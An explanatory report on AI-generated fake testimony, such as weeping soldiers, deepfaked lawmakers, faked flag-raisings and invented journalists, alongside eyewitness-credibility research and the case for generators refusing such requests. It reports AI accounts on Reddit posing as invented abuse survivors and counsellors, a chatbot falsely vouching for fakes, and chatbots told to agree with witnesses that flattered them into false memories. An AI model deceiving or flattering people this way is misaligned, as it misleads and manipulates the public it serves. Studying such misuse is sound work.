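# Synthetic first-person testimony: what AI systems should refuse to make and how they should assess it

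## What synthetic testimony is and where it has appeared

Synthetic testimony is AI-generated text, audio or video in which a speaker claims first-hand or official knowledge, but no such person made the statement. By late 2025, commercial products could turn a one- or two-sentence prompt into a video of a soldier talking into his phone. Most of the known cases come from the war in Ukraine. Others come from the Iran war of 2026, an academic experiment on Reddit, and a state influence campaign that published under the names of invented journalists.

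A recording of an event and testimony about it persuade in different ways. Security-camera footage of a car crash is evidence because light from the crash reached the lens. When a driver says afterwards that the other car ran a red light, the listener has to take the driver's word, which is sensible only if the driver could see the light and is honest about it. Much of what circulates online is both recording and testimony. A video of a soldier describing a retreat is a recording of him talking, but it is only testimony about the retreat, which the camera never shows. The term "testimonial media" covers any recording or text that someone offers as a person's own account, genuine or not.

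AI can fake an event or a speaker, and a fake speaker is in one respect harder to refute. People who live on a street can contradict a video of an explosion that never happened there, but hardly anyone else could confirm or deny a speaker's account of his own fear, or of what an officer told him in private. A fake speaker also can't be questioned, because he doesn't exist.

### Three kinds of speaker and two questions

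An invented witness is a speaker who does not exist. In one clip from the spring of 2026, an invented woman soldier in American uniform, surrounded by snow and ice, tells her parents that she is freezing and soaked but standing her ground.

A borrowed likeness uses a real person's face or voice to deliver words that are not theirs. *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics unit, DFRLab, describes an early wartime case from March 2022. Hackers broke into a Ukrainian television network's news ticker and ran messages saying that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had fled Kyiv and that Ukrainians should lay down their arms. On the same day, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered likeness of a person) in which Zelenskyy appeared to say much the same thing. Zelenskyy himself filmed a short video dismissing the ticker messages as a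 childish provocation.

A disclosed re-creation is a synthetic speaker that its makers openly present as AI-made. In 2025, for example, a dead man's family showed an Arizona court an avatar of him.

Some items don't fit neatly into one of these kinds. One example is a propaganda video that puts a real Russian streamer's face on an invented Ukrainian conscript. Kohanets's *Russia’s Deepfake Male Faces Flood Social Media*, citing reporting by *The Washington Post*, describes another: "digital resurrections", videos in which Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine smile, speak or walk towards heaven. The animation costs about $30 and the voice another $30. Whether such a clip is a disclosed re-creation or a borrowed likeness depends on what viewers learn about how it was made, and a clip that starts out with a notice can easily lose it when someone reposts it.

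Every item of testimonial media raises two questions that people often confuse: whether it is genuine, meaning that it comes from the person it seems to come from, and whether its account is true. Authentication, which means showing that an item is what the person offering it says it is, answers only the first. A real conscript can lie in a genuine video. An AI-generated conscript can also complain of a shortage or a bad officer that real conscripts do face, so exposing the fake does not settle whether the complaint is true. This matters in Ukraine, where real soldiers film their daily lives at the front and the fakes imitate those films.

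### The weeping soldiers

In early November 2025, as Russian troops besieged the eastern Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, social media filled with fake videos of young men in Ukrainian uniform sobbing as they rode to the front. In one, a man in the back of a military vehicle says, "I don't want to die. I'm only 23. Please help me." *Videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers are fake* (2025), a fact check by the German public broadcaster DW, traced that clip through hundreds of posts in a dozen languages. The most popular copy, posted by a Hungarian account on X, had at least 1.8 million views. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Viral video of crying Ukrainian soldier sent to front lines is fake*, found that the clip spread most heavily in Germany and Hungary.

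DW found three problems with the clip. The helmet fitted badly and did not match Ukrainian issue, and a facial recognition search led to Vladimir Ivanov, a streamer from St Petersburg who uses the name Kussia88. Those two findings concern whether the clip was genuine, while the third concerns the story told in it. Ukraine had lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024 and never to 23, so a story of forced mobilisation at 23 would have been doubtful even from a real man.

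The clip seems to have started on a TikTok account named @fantomoko, which posted dozens like it. Most drew a few thousand views, but one passed 1.5 million and another 2.1 million. Several used the face of Alexei Gubanov, a Russian streamer and critic of Vladimir Putin who lives in New York. Gubanov told DW that he had "absolutely no connection" to the clips. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) quotes his YouTube response, in which he said that many people believed them.

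NBC News examined 21 videos of this type. At least half carried the small moving logo of Sora 2, the video generator OpenAI had released that autumn, according to scroll.media's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*. The logo is a watermark, a visible or hidden mark that a generator puts in its output. Uploaders had partly hidden it in some clips and put text over it in others. Only eight of the 21 videos contained any spoken Ukrainian; most of the soldiers spoke Russian. TikTok removed the clips that NBC found there. YouTube removed one channel and left two other videos up with an AI label, while reposts kept circulating on X and Facebook.

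Other fact-checkers found cruder faults. Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* mentions a soldier from the same TikTok account who appeared to weep blood. Agence France-Presse, whose findings Euromaidan Press reports, noticed a man walking normally in a leg cast and a stretcher floating in the air. *Sora Videos Of Ukrainian Soldiers Surrendering In Pokrovsk* (Malashenko, 2025) reports that a generator's watermark also exposed a related set of clips, which showed Ukrainian troops surrendering en masse in Pokrovsk. These clips were mostly fake recordings of an event rather than testimony, but they supported the weeping men's story, and a viewer who saw both might have taken one as confirmation of the other.

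When X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether the videos were real, it wrongly told them in several languages that the footage was not AI-generated, as Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* reports.

Videos of this kind kept appearing after the account that made them famous was gone. Sensity AI, a deepfake detection company, assembled a core set of 60 manipulated videos and found more than 1,000 similar ones. In *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe how Sensity saw the clips spread. A new or anonymous account uploads a clip to TikTok or Telegram, where it collects likes and comments. Other accounts then repost it on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and finally pro-Russian military bloggers or pro-Kremlin sites pick up the story. Some of the clips combine authentic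 footage with AI-generated parts, which makes inconsistencies harder to spot. "The old fear was one fake video of a president," Sensity's founder, Francesco Cavalli, told them. Cavalli now worries about thousands of clips for small audiences, none of which needs to go viral.

Reports from 2026 describe videos of this kind. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* relays an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske into three viral videos from early May with invented soldiers, rabbis and other figures of authority. One, which claimed that soldiers die so that politicians can buy villas, reached about 900,000 views. LB.ua's *У мережі поширили дипфейк від українського військового який нібито планує здійснити СЗЧ* (2026) reports that in August Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, exposed a video of a supposed soldier of the 5th Assault Brigade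 announcing that he would desert. LB.ua's *Росія запустила ШІ-фейк про військовослужбовців 119-ї бригади тероборони* (2026) covers a video from ten days later, in which supposed soldiers from the 119th Territorial Defence Brigade complained about their commanders and said they had fled the front. Both brigades are real, which gives the invented soldiers some credibility but also gives fact-checkers a unit to contact. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading new series of AI videos imitating “street interviews with Ukrainians”* describes fake interviews in which invented passers-by call for peace at any cost and blame the Ukrainian authorities for the lack of it.

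American versions appeared during the Iran war. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated videos of US service members, many of them in tears. Together the accounts had more than 174,000 followers and 24.9 million views. The soldiers followed much the same script. They greeted Mum and Dad, described some hardship, mentioned the safety of the American people and asked viewers to follow the account. Small errors showed that the videos were fake. One soldier's name tape was gibberish and the "U.S." on her uniform had three full stops; on other uniforms the rank badge was in the wrong place or missing. Some clips carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator. Some videos were labelled as AI-generated, yet commenters still wrote as though the soldier were real. The accounts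 were gone by 15 April, after Tuquero had asked the platforms about them.

### Lawmakers, regiments and flags

In August 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, reported deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread the clips, which drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). A single fake clip of a weeping conscript could draw far more. Deepfakes of officials are also easy to dispute, because the official can be reached and can deny the words. But if people believe the clip, a lawmaker's statement is itself a political event, while one frightened soldier's statement is weak evidence about the army as a whole.

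Military units have also used AI to support claims about their own success. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front line in Ukraine, counted at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos between 1 June and 30 August 2026. Most showed Russian soldiers raising flags in settlements that Russia had not taken. The count rose from eight in June to 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detectors, which are software that estimates from an item's content whether it is AI-generated, flagged at least ten of the videos with high confidence. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) warns that detectors miss alterations that are obvious to a trained eye. The true total is therefore probably higher than ten, though the 35 are only suspected cases.

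Analysts usually test battlefield footage by geolocation, matching its buildings and tree lines to satellite images. These videos pass that test, apparently because their makers had an AI model insert the soldier and the flag into real footage of each village. Errors in the inserted parts gave the videos away. The soldier near Bilyi Kolodyaz was impossibly tall, and the flag in Mykolaipillya melted into a roof. Quick cuts and sudden zooms kept the inserted figures on screen only briefly.

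These videos show events, and the people in them need not speak. They belong here because units used them to support official testimony. A regiment that reports capturing a village is testifying to its superiors and the public, and the flag video is its evidence. ISW suspects that some units published the footage to persuade the Russian leadership that they had met their deadlines. Officers were reportedly dismissed in at least two cases. A Russian source claimed on 30 July that the general in charge of the northern grouping had dismissed the commander of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of its battalion commanders after the Bilyi Kolodyaz video. On 5 December the military analyst Rob Lee said that the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander near Dobropillia, further south, for similar deception. NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to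 fake battlefield gains* (2026) adds that ISW could not tell whether this was an attempt at reform or an isolated punishment. Neither case has official confirmation. Such videos continued to appear, and *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes one from mid-November that purported to show an artillery strike in Druzhkivka.

### Invented people in text

Written testimony is easy to fabricate because a writer can claim any past without showing a face. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who succeed, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion. The researchers did not tell the users about the experiment, and they told the moderators only after collecting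 the data. Some accounts claimed personal histories that suited their arguments. One wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers falsely told the model that the forum's users had given informed consent.

The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that a machine was writing them. The experiment compared generic comments with comments fitted to the poster's inferred age, sex and politics, and with comments in the forum's own style. It did not compare comments with and without an invented life story, so the effect of invented testimony cannot be separated from the effect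 of the argument's quality. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers decided not to publish.

The second text case involves a more modest authority, that of a reporter. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, published by The Record that month, relays OpenAI's description of the Iranian campaign. The operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Readers take a byline to mean that a real person made the calls and checked the facts, but these journalists did not exist. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, which presented invented information as official without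 needing a fake official to vouch for it. OpenAI can examine its customers' accounts, which outside fact-checkers cannot do.

### Motives and effects

The deepfaked lawmakers, the flag videos and the Iranian bylines are the clearest cases of propaganda, because their content serves one side and partisan channels or state operators spread it. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes the clearest commercial case, a network of channels with synthetic news anchors, AI-written scripts and invented headlines about the war. The network reported in one video that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The crying Americans look commercial too. One wept while he promoted a shop link, and a page named "Brave Marine" led to a job site whose registered telephone number had previously been linked to fraud. However,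 Facebook said that the pages it removed earned no money from the platform, so some of these accounts may have profited elsewhere or not at all. Research was the motive in the Zurich case and apparently in no other.

The source and motive of the clips of weeping Ukrainian soldiers are harder to establish. Several outlets attribute them to Russia, and pro-Russian channels certainly used them, but NBC News could not establish who created or coordinated the 21 it examined. An account that posts dozens of near-identical sobbing soldiers behaves much like the accounts Tuquero found, and @fantomoko may have been seeking views as much as trying to damage Ukraine's morale. The motive matters little to viewers but somewhat to anyone designing a safeguard, because a person who wants advertising money may give up when a generator becomes inconvenient, while a state can pay for another one. When OpenAI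 wound Sora down in 2026, ISW expected Russian sources to move to Seedance, a Chinese video generator they were already using, or to other generators.

There is little evidence about the effects of these videos and posts. View counts don't measure belief. Gubanov's remark and the comments under the American videos suggest that a fair number of people were fooled, but nobody has measured whether the Ukrainian clips changed any votes in Hungary or led any soldiers to go home. The head of an American military families' network told Tuquero that such videos heighten anxiety among relatives, which is credible but is one person's impression. For the lawmakers' deepfakes, only a view count is available. OpenAI found that the Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments drew little attention, although their articles were published, and that some of the Russian operation's claims spread far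 enough to prompt official denials. The flag videos may have mattered most among national leaders. At least four of them accompanied the claim in early July that Russia had seized Kostyantynivka, which Putin reportedly pressed on Donald Trump by telephone on 4 July. It is impossible to tell how much the videos added to what Putin would have said anyway. Only the Zurich experiment measured changes of mind, and it did not separate the effect of the false biography from that of the argument.

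### Four answers

People have proposed four main remedies for synthetic testimony. Companies that run generators can refuse requests such as one for a weeping conscript who will pass as real. They can instead allow synthetic speakers on condition that a label, a watermark or a plain statement discloses that AI made them. Makers of cameras and software can attach a provenance record, signed data that travels with a file and records how it was made and edited, so that people can trust recordings with a known origin. Finally, whoever has to rely on an account can require the party offering it to show that it is what they say it is, as courts do. A California court did this in 2025 when a litigant submitted a fabricated witness.

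## What makes a witness convincing and what makes one accurate

Listeners can rarely check a witness's memory directly, so they rely on signs such as how sure the witness sounds, how detailed the account is and whether the witness seems upset. Some experiments measure whether a sign makes people believe a witness, while others measure whether witnesses who show it are right more often. The two sets of results often differ, and nearly all of them come from studies of human witnesses.

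### What makes people believe

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently told an American jury that Ronald Cotton had raped her. It convicted him largely on her word, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) recounts that she had been far less sure at first. She hesitated over a set of police photographs for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Encouragement from the police made her surer. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined DNA exonerations in which an eyewitness had picked the wrong person, and he found the same high confidence at trial in every one.

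Small changes in questioning can also produce confidence. Lewandowsky's *The dark side of easy questions* describes an experiment in which Michael and Garry changed only the order of witnesses' questions. Jurors had more faith in a witness who had started out highly confident.

Detail can also persuade. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) asked people to act as jurors in a civil case about a car that had hit a pedestrian. The two sides gave conflicting eyewitness accounts, and the researchers varied how detailed each one was. The relative amount of detail affected which side the jurors found credible and the share of negligence they assigned to each party. The effect is not dependable, though. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites four studies from 1994 in which Bell and Jones found no statistically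 significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty. It also cites a 1981 experiment by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less well, probably because studying a face leaves less attention for the surroundings.

There is more research on displayed emotion. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) pooled studies of how a complainant's distress affects whether people believe her. The 20 studies had 3,128 participants, including criminal justice professionals, community members and mock jurors (University of Queensland, 2019). Participants found distressed complainants more credible than those who controlled their feelings or showed other emotions, although emotional demeanour is unrelated to a witness's honesty or accuracy. The few studies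 of male victims and of other crimes have mixed results, so it is uncertain how far the effect applies to a weeping conscript.

People are little better than chance at spotting lies from behaviour. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Police officers, judges and psychiatrists have no advantage. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* gives averages between 53% and 55% for both professionals and novices.

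*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) discusses whether people may look for the wrong signs or liars and truth-tellers may behave too much alike. There is evidence for both. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) points out that people around the world expect liars to avoid eye contact and fidget. Yet a large review of 158 possible cues found that nearly three quarters had no relation to lying. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of research have not found one reliable non-verbal sign.

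Each of these judgments is a guess about the witness's mind. A juror who trusts detailed testimony assumes that a witness who remembers small details also remembers the face, and a viewer who trusts tears assumes that a real event caused them. But the sobbing soldier from Pokrovsk has no memories to draw details from, and software generated his tears. Looking for nervousness doesn't help either, because a synthetic speaker isn't trying to hide anything.

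### When confidence is informative

Courts have become wary of confident witnesses, partly because of cases like Cotton's. Wixted and Wells argue that this goes too far, because a witness's confidence can be very informative at the first test of memory. Their evidence comes from lineups, in which a witness looks at a suspect among "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. They set five conditions for a good lineup:

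- It contains only one suspect.
- The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
- The witness states a level of confidence immediately.

Across 15 experiments that used the same 100-point confidence scale, Wixted and Wells found that witnesses who picked a suspect were right 63.7% of the time when their confidence was 0 to 20, and 97.1% of the time when it was 90 to 100. These percentages are the share of picked suspects who were guilty. They exclude witnesses who picked a filler, since the police already know that fillers are innocent.

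Most of these experiments put the culprit in half of the lineups, so random picking would have been 50% accurate. An accuracy of 97.1% means a highly confident witness was about 33 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. The culprit may be present less often in real police lineups. If only a quarter of them contained the culprit, the same ratio would give an accuracy of about 92%.

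Unfair lineups do more damage to the accuracy of confident witnesses. In one experiment, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye, and in the unfair lineups only the suspect had it. Highly confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time in those lineups, compared with about 86% in the fair ones. In other experiments with unfair lineups, highly confident witnesses were right between 70% and 88% of the time.

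Feedback also makes confidence a less reliable guide to accuracy. In 1998 Wells and Bradfield showed people a lineup without the culprit, so everyone who chose someone was wrong. Some then heard a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect." Those who had heard it remembered being more confident when they chose, and reported a better view of the culprit and closer attention, than those who had not. The remark affected witnesses who denied its influence as much as those who admitted it. A later meta-analysis, which Wixted and Wells cite, found that such remarks raise confidence in mistaken identifications by about one standard deviation. The effect is weaker for correct identifications, so feedback narrows the gap in confidence between witnesses who are right and those who are wrong.

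The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* covers 134 witnesses to real crimes who viewed lineups in the United Kingdom. Before the witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler, their answers to several questions reliably distinguished the two groups, but learning the result changed those answers.

This research does not apply even to an honest soldier's video. Wixted and Wells included only studies of recognising faces, whereas a soldier who describes a retreat is recalling details. He has also usually told the story before he films it, perhaps to friends who agreed with him, so the video is not the first test of his memory. A synthetic soldier has no memory to test, and whoever made the clip could generate many versions and upload the most convincing.

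### Judging the words

Some psychologists ignore behaviour and analyse what a witness says. Criteria-based content analysis, developed largely for children's statements, is a list of 19 features that should be more common in accounts of real experience, such as reported conversation, spontaneous corrections and a story that jumps about in time. Reality monitoring uses eight criteria based on the theory that memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them.

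Bogaard and colleagues put the average success rate of tools of this kind at around 70%, which is better than unaided judgment. Suppose a tool is 70% accurate on both true and false accounts, and 100 of 1,000 accounts are false. It would catch 70 of the false accounts and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 true ones, so nearly four in five flagged accounts would be true.

Few people know which verbal cues help to tell true statements from false ones. Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 people about 17 cues, ten of which earlier research had linked to truth or lying. As a group, the participants recognised only two of the ten, coherence and inconsistency. They thought spontaneous corrections were a sign of lying, but truth-tellers make more of them. Each participant then judged eight statements about an unpleasant experience, four true and four false, as video, audio or a transcript. The format made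 no significant difference to accuracy. People with more correct beliefs about the cues rated true statements as slightly more credible, but they were no better at recognising lies.

Both methods compare a person's memory with the same person's imagination. A language model has neither, but it was trained on many first-hand accounts and can imitate the corrections and reported conversations in them. Bogaard and colleagues used statements by human speakers, so their experiment doesn't show how well these methods would work on AI-written ones.

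### The five factors of Neil v. Biggers

American courts have their own checklist for judging an eyewitness identification, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Neil v. Biggers* (1972). A stranger had raped a Tennessee woman in January 1965. Seven months later, two detectives walked a single suspect past her, a procedure known as a showup, and she said she had "no doubt" that he was the man. The Court accepted that the showup may have been suggestive and named five factors for deciding whether her identification was still reliable. The table below applies them to the viral clip of a conscript who says he is 23.

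| Factor | What it tests in a real witness | What the conscript clip offers |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to view | Whether the witness could see the culprit | The inside of a vehicle in which nobody sat |
| Degree of attention | How closely the witness was watching | No observer |
| Accuracy of the earlier description | Whether the witness's first account fits the person identified | No earlier account, only similar clips from the same TikTok account |
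| Certainty at the confrontation | How sure the witness was on seeing the suspect | A tone of voice that software produced |
| Time since the crime | How much the witness may have forgotten | An upload date, but no event to count from |

The factors are meant for identifying a culprit, so applying them to a soldier's story takes them beyond their purpose. They still show how much courts take for granted, since each assumes that the witness exists and was present at the event.

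In the Tennessee case the Court found that the woman had spent up to half an hour with her attacker, partly under a full moon, and had given the police an unusually thorough description. The seven-month gap would normally have counted heavily against her identification, but the Court discounted it because she had looked at other suspects and between 30 and 40 photographs without identifying anyone. Three justices dissented from this part of the ruling. They pointed out that a lower court had concluded from the same evidence that she had not had a good view and could not describe the man well. They objected mainly to the Court overturning findings that two lower courts shared, but their dissent also shows how much judges can disagree when they apply the factors to the same evidence.

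In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to weigh the five factors against the "corrupting effect" of a suggestive procedure. The National Academies' *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) describes this test as the constitutional standard for identification evidence. But courts rely largely on the witness for several of the factors, and the feedback experiments show that a suggestive remark leads witnesses to report a better view, closer attention and greater certainty. A suggestive procedure can therefore make an identification look more reliable on the test that should catch the problem.

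A witness's confidence is the most disputed factor. Georgia's supreme court advised trial judges in 2005 to stop telling jurors that they could consider it, and Utah's made a similar ruling in 2012. Wixted and Wells object that these courts did not distinguish confidence at the first identification from confidence at trial. They note that most people who were misidentified and later cleared by DNA had first been picked out with low confidence, a warning that a jury would miss if it ignored confidence. The dispute matters less for synthetic testimony, because a clip offers no first identification to go back to.

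### When convincing cues cost nothing

A cue is useful only if it occurs at different rates in honest and false accounts. Suppose that 60% of honest accounts and 30% of false ones contain a spontaneous correction, such as "it was Tuesday, no, Wednesday". Hearing one then doubles the odds that the account is honest. But a generator can easily add corrections to any script. If its users match the honest rate, 60% of false accounts will also contain a correction, and hearing one will no longer change the odds. If they put one in every script, hearing a correction will cut the odds of honesty by two fifths, and a real witness who corrects himself will seem less credible.

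How fast this happens depends on what share of false accounts come from generators. If only a tenth do, and those contain corrections as often as honest accounts do, then 33% of all false accounts contain a correction, and hearing one still multiplies the odds that an account is honest by 1.8.

Synthetic testimony can do little to reduce the value of cues that were already weak. Distress, for example, never indicated honesty. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, so a lie was only 1.2 times as likely as a truth to be judged deceptive. The corresponding ratio is about 2.3 for a content-based tool that is right 70% of the time, so content-based methods could lose more of their value.

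Human liars could always fake tears and add detail, and a patient one could study the criteria. But a propagandist who wanted a fake soldier used to need money, a uniform and an actor who might later talk, and can now generate one with a sentence or two of instructions. So far, many people who make these clips have taken little advantage of this, as the Russian-speaking Ukrainians and the near-identical American scripts show.

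Viewers respond to credibility cues in a synthetic witness. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash. All but a control group then watched a video of less than a minute in which an AI-made woman said she had seen a local politician driving the car. Some first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false. Participants then rated the politician's guilt on a scale from −3 to 3, with "impossible to say" in the middle.

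The video of the woman accusing the politician raised ratings of his guilt, and the warning reduced this effect but did not remove it. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Participants rated the politician guiltier when she was introduced as a doctor. Although she did not exist, her reputation explained about 10% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 6% for the warning. Her reputation had no effect on whether participants thought the video was a deepfake. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect that the video had when she was introduced as a doctor and there was no warning.

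Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, compared a deepfake with a real video. Without a warning, 49 of 56 people who saw the deepfake judged the woman in the story guilty, as did 50 of 60 who saw the real video. After a specific warning, 28 of 50 deepfake viewers still judged her guilty.

Research on human witnesses may not apply to synthetic ones. Earlier studies mostly found that people believe speakers with a standard native accent more readily than speakers with a foreign one. In the first experiment by Spearing and colleagues, however, British participants found the accusation more reliable in an Indian accent than in a British one, perhaps because they noticed flaws in the synthetic voice more easily when the accent was familiar. *Avatars and humans may not elicit the same accent-related biases*, a study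 of mock jurors, also suggests that people may judge avatars and human witnesses differently.

Other evidence depends on facts outside the file, which a generator cannot change:

- **Identity.** A named person can confirm or deny a statement, and a face can lead to a name, as the conscript's did.
- **Access to the scene.** A brigade can check whether a man served in it and where it was that week.
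- **Answers to questions.** A recorded clip cannot answer any. A language model can invent replies, so the useful questions are those whose answers the questioner can check and the internet does not contain.
- **Corroboration.** This is support for an account from sources independent of it. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* gives phone taps, security cameras and GPS data as examples.

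None of these checks is foolproof. A fake that uses a real person's likeness may pass an identity check, and fake clips can seem to corroborate each other, as those from Pokrovsk did. But a forger has to defeat each check separately, which takes more effort than adding tears.

The argument that cues lose their value when they are easy to produce goes beyond these experiments. Spearing and colleagues, like Clark and Lewandowsky, measured whether people believe a synthetic accusation. A direct test would mix honest, dishonest and synthetic accounts and measure how well each cue separates them. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses invented rates, and the real ones are unknown. If the argument is right, honest people whose experience left no outside trace lose the most, because listeners have only their account to go on.

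### False memories in real witnesses

AI can also change what a real witness remembers. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes and had them play Pac-Man for another two. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a different second set of images. The control group saw the same photographs again. For the other three groups, the researchers had used AI to alter details in 12 of the photographs, to turn the originals into five-second videos, or to do both. One edit added a military vehicle, and another changed a woman's expression. Finally, everyone answered questions about the original photographs.

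| Second set of images | False memories, out of 12 | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.3 | – |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 | 1.25 times |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 1.67 times |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 2.05 times |

People who saw videos of the edited photographs were also more confident in their false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.5 in the control group. This happened even though the altered images were labelled "AI-enhanced image". However, the participants had seen photographs of strangers for a few seconds each, and a person's memory of a battle may be harder to change.

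A conversation can have a similar effect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. They answered on a form, to a scripted chatbot, or to a language-model chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with each answer and elaborate on it.

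| Condition | False memories on the five misleading points | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The gap between the agreeing chatbot group and the control group narrowed over the week because the control group's memories got worse, but the chatbot group remained more confident in its false memories. When a participant accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot confirmed the answer and praised the person's attention, much like the officer's remark in Wells and Bradfield's experiments. Chan and colleagues did not test a chatbot that asked neutral questions, so their result is evidence of a risk from flattering interviewers more than from AI interviewers in general.

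These findings weaken corroboration, the strongest of the remaining checks. Agreement between two witnesses is good evidence only if they formed their accounts independently. A soldier who was in Pokrovsk and later watched fake clips of the surrender might sincerely come to remember part of the clips as something he saw there. No experiment has tested this with soldiers or with synthetic testimony. An interviewer can reduce the risk by taking the witness's account first, then asking which videos the witness has seen.

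## The view that generators should refuse to fabricate witnesses

Checks on a witness's identity, whereabouts and independence begin only after a clip has reached an audience. A company that runs a generator can act earlier, when a user requests, for example, a video of a weeping conscript. The large developers' rules already prohibit most synthetic testimony that aims to deceive. The dispute is mainly about whether a generator can detect such requests, how much legitimate work it would refuse by mistake, and whether refusing helps when other generators will comply.

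### The case for stopping it at the source

A refusal takes effect before anyone has been fooled, whereas a correction works only if it reaches the people who saw the fake. Fact-checkers traced the clip of the 23-year-old conscript only after it had gone viral. The experiments with synthetic accusers also found that warnings remove only part of a fake accusation's effect.

The company also has more to go on than a fact-checker, who has only the clip. It can see the request, the account behind it and everything else that account has asked for. One request for a sobbing soldier might be for a film, but 40 from the same account in a week probably aren't. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes influence operations that Anthropic found and disrupted among its own users between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic shared what it learned with the authorities and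 other companies where appropriate.

Labels are a weaker safeguard because they depend on everyone who later handles the file. In *OpenAI's Sora*, a NewsGuard investigation, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) found that a free tool could remove the visible logo from a Sora video in about four minutes, leaving only slight blurring. They also identified three Sora clips, supposedly of police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters, that drew millions of views with the logo intact, and many users seemed to believe them. In a later NewsGuard test built on 20 videos, Grok failed to recognize watermarked Sora videos as fake in 30% of its attempts and ChatGPT in 7.5%. Without the watermark, the failure rates were 95% and 92.5%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*.

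Fabricated witnesses harm real ones as well as the audience. A soldier with a true complaint about his officer has to compete with invented soldiers who cry more convincingly, and the officer can dismiss him as one more fake. Labeling the fakes does little to help him if viewers respond by doubting every soldier who cries on camera.

Refusal also takes little away from the honest user. Someone who opposes conscription loses only the false evidence, since he can still argue in his own name, quote a real conscript or write a play. This seems to me the best argument for refusal, but it works only if the generator can distinguish the false evidence from the play.

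### What the companies' rules prohibit

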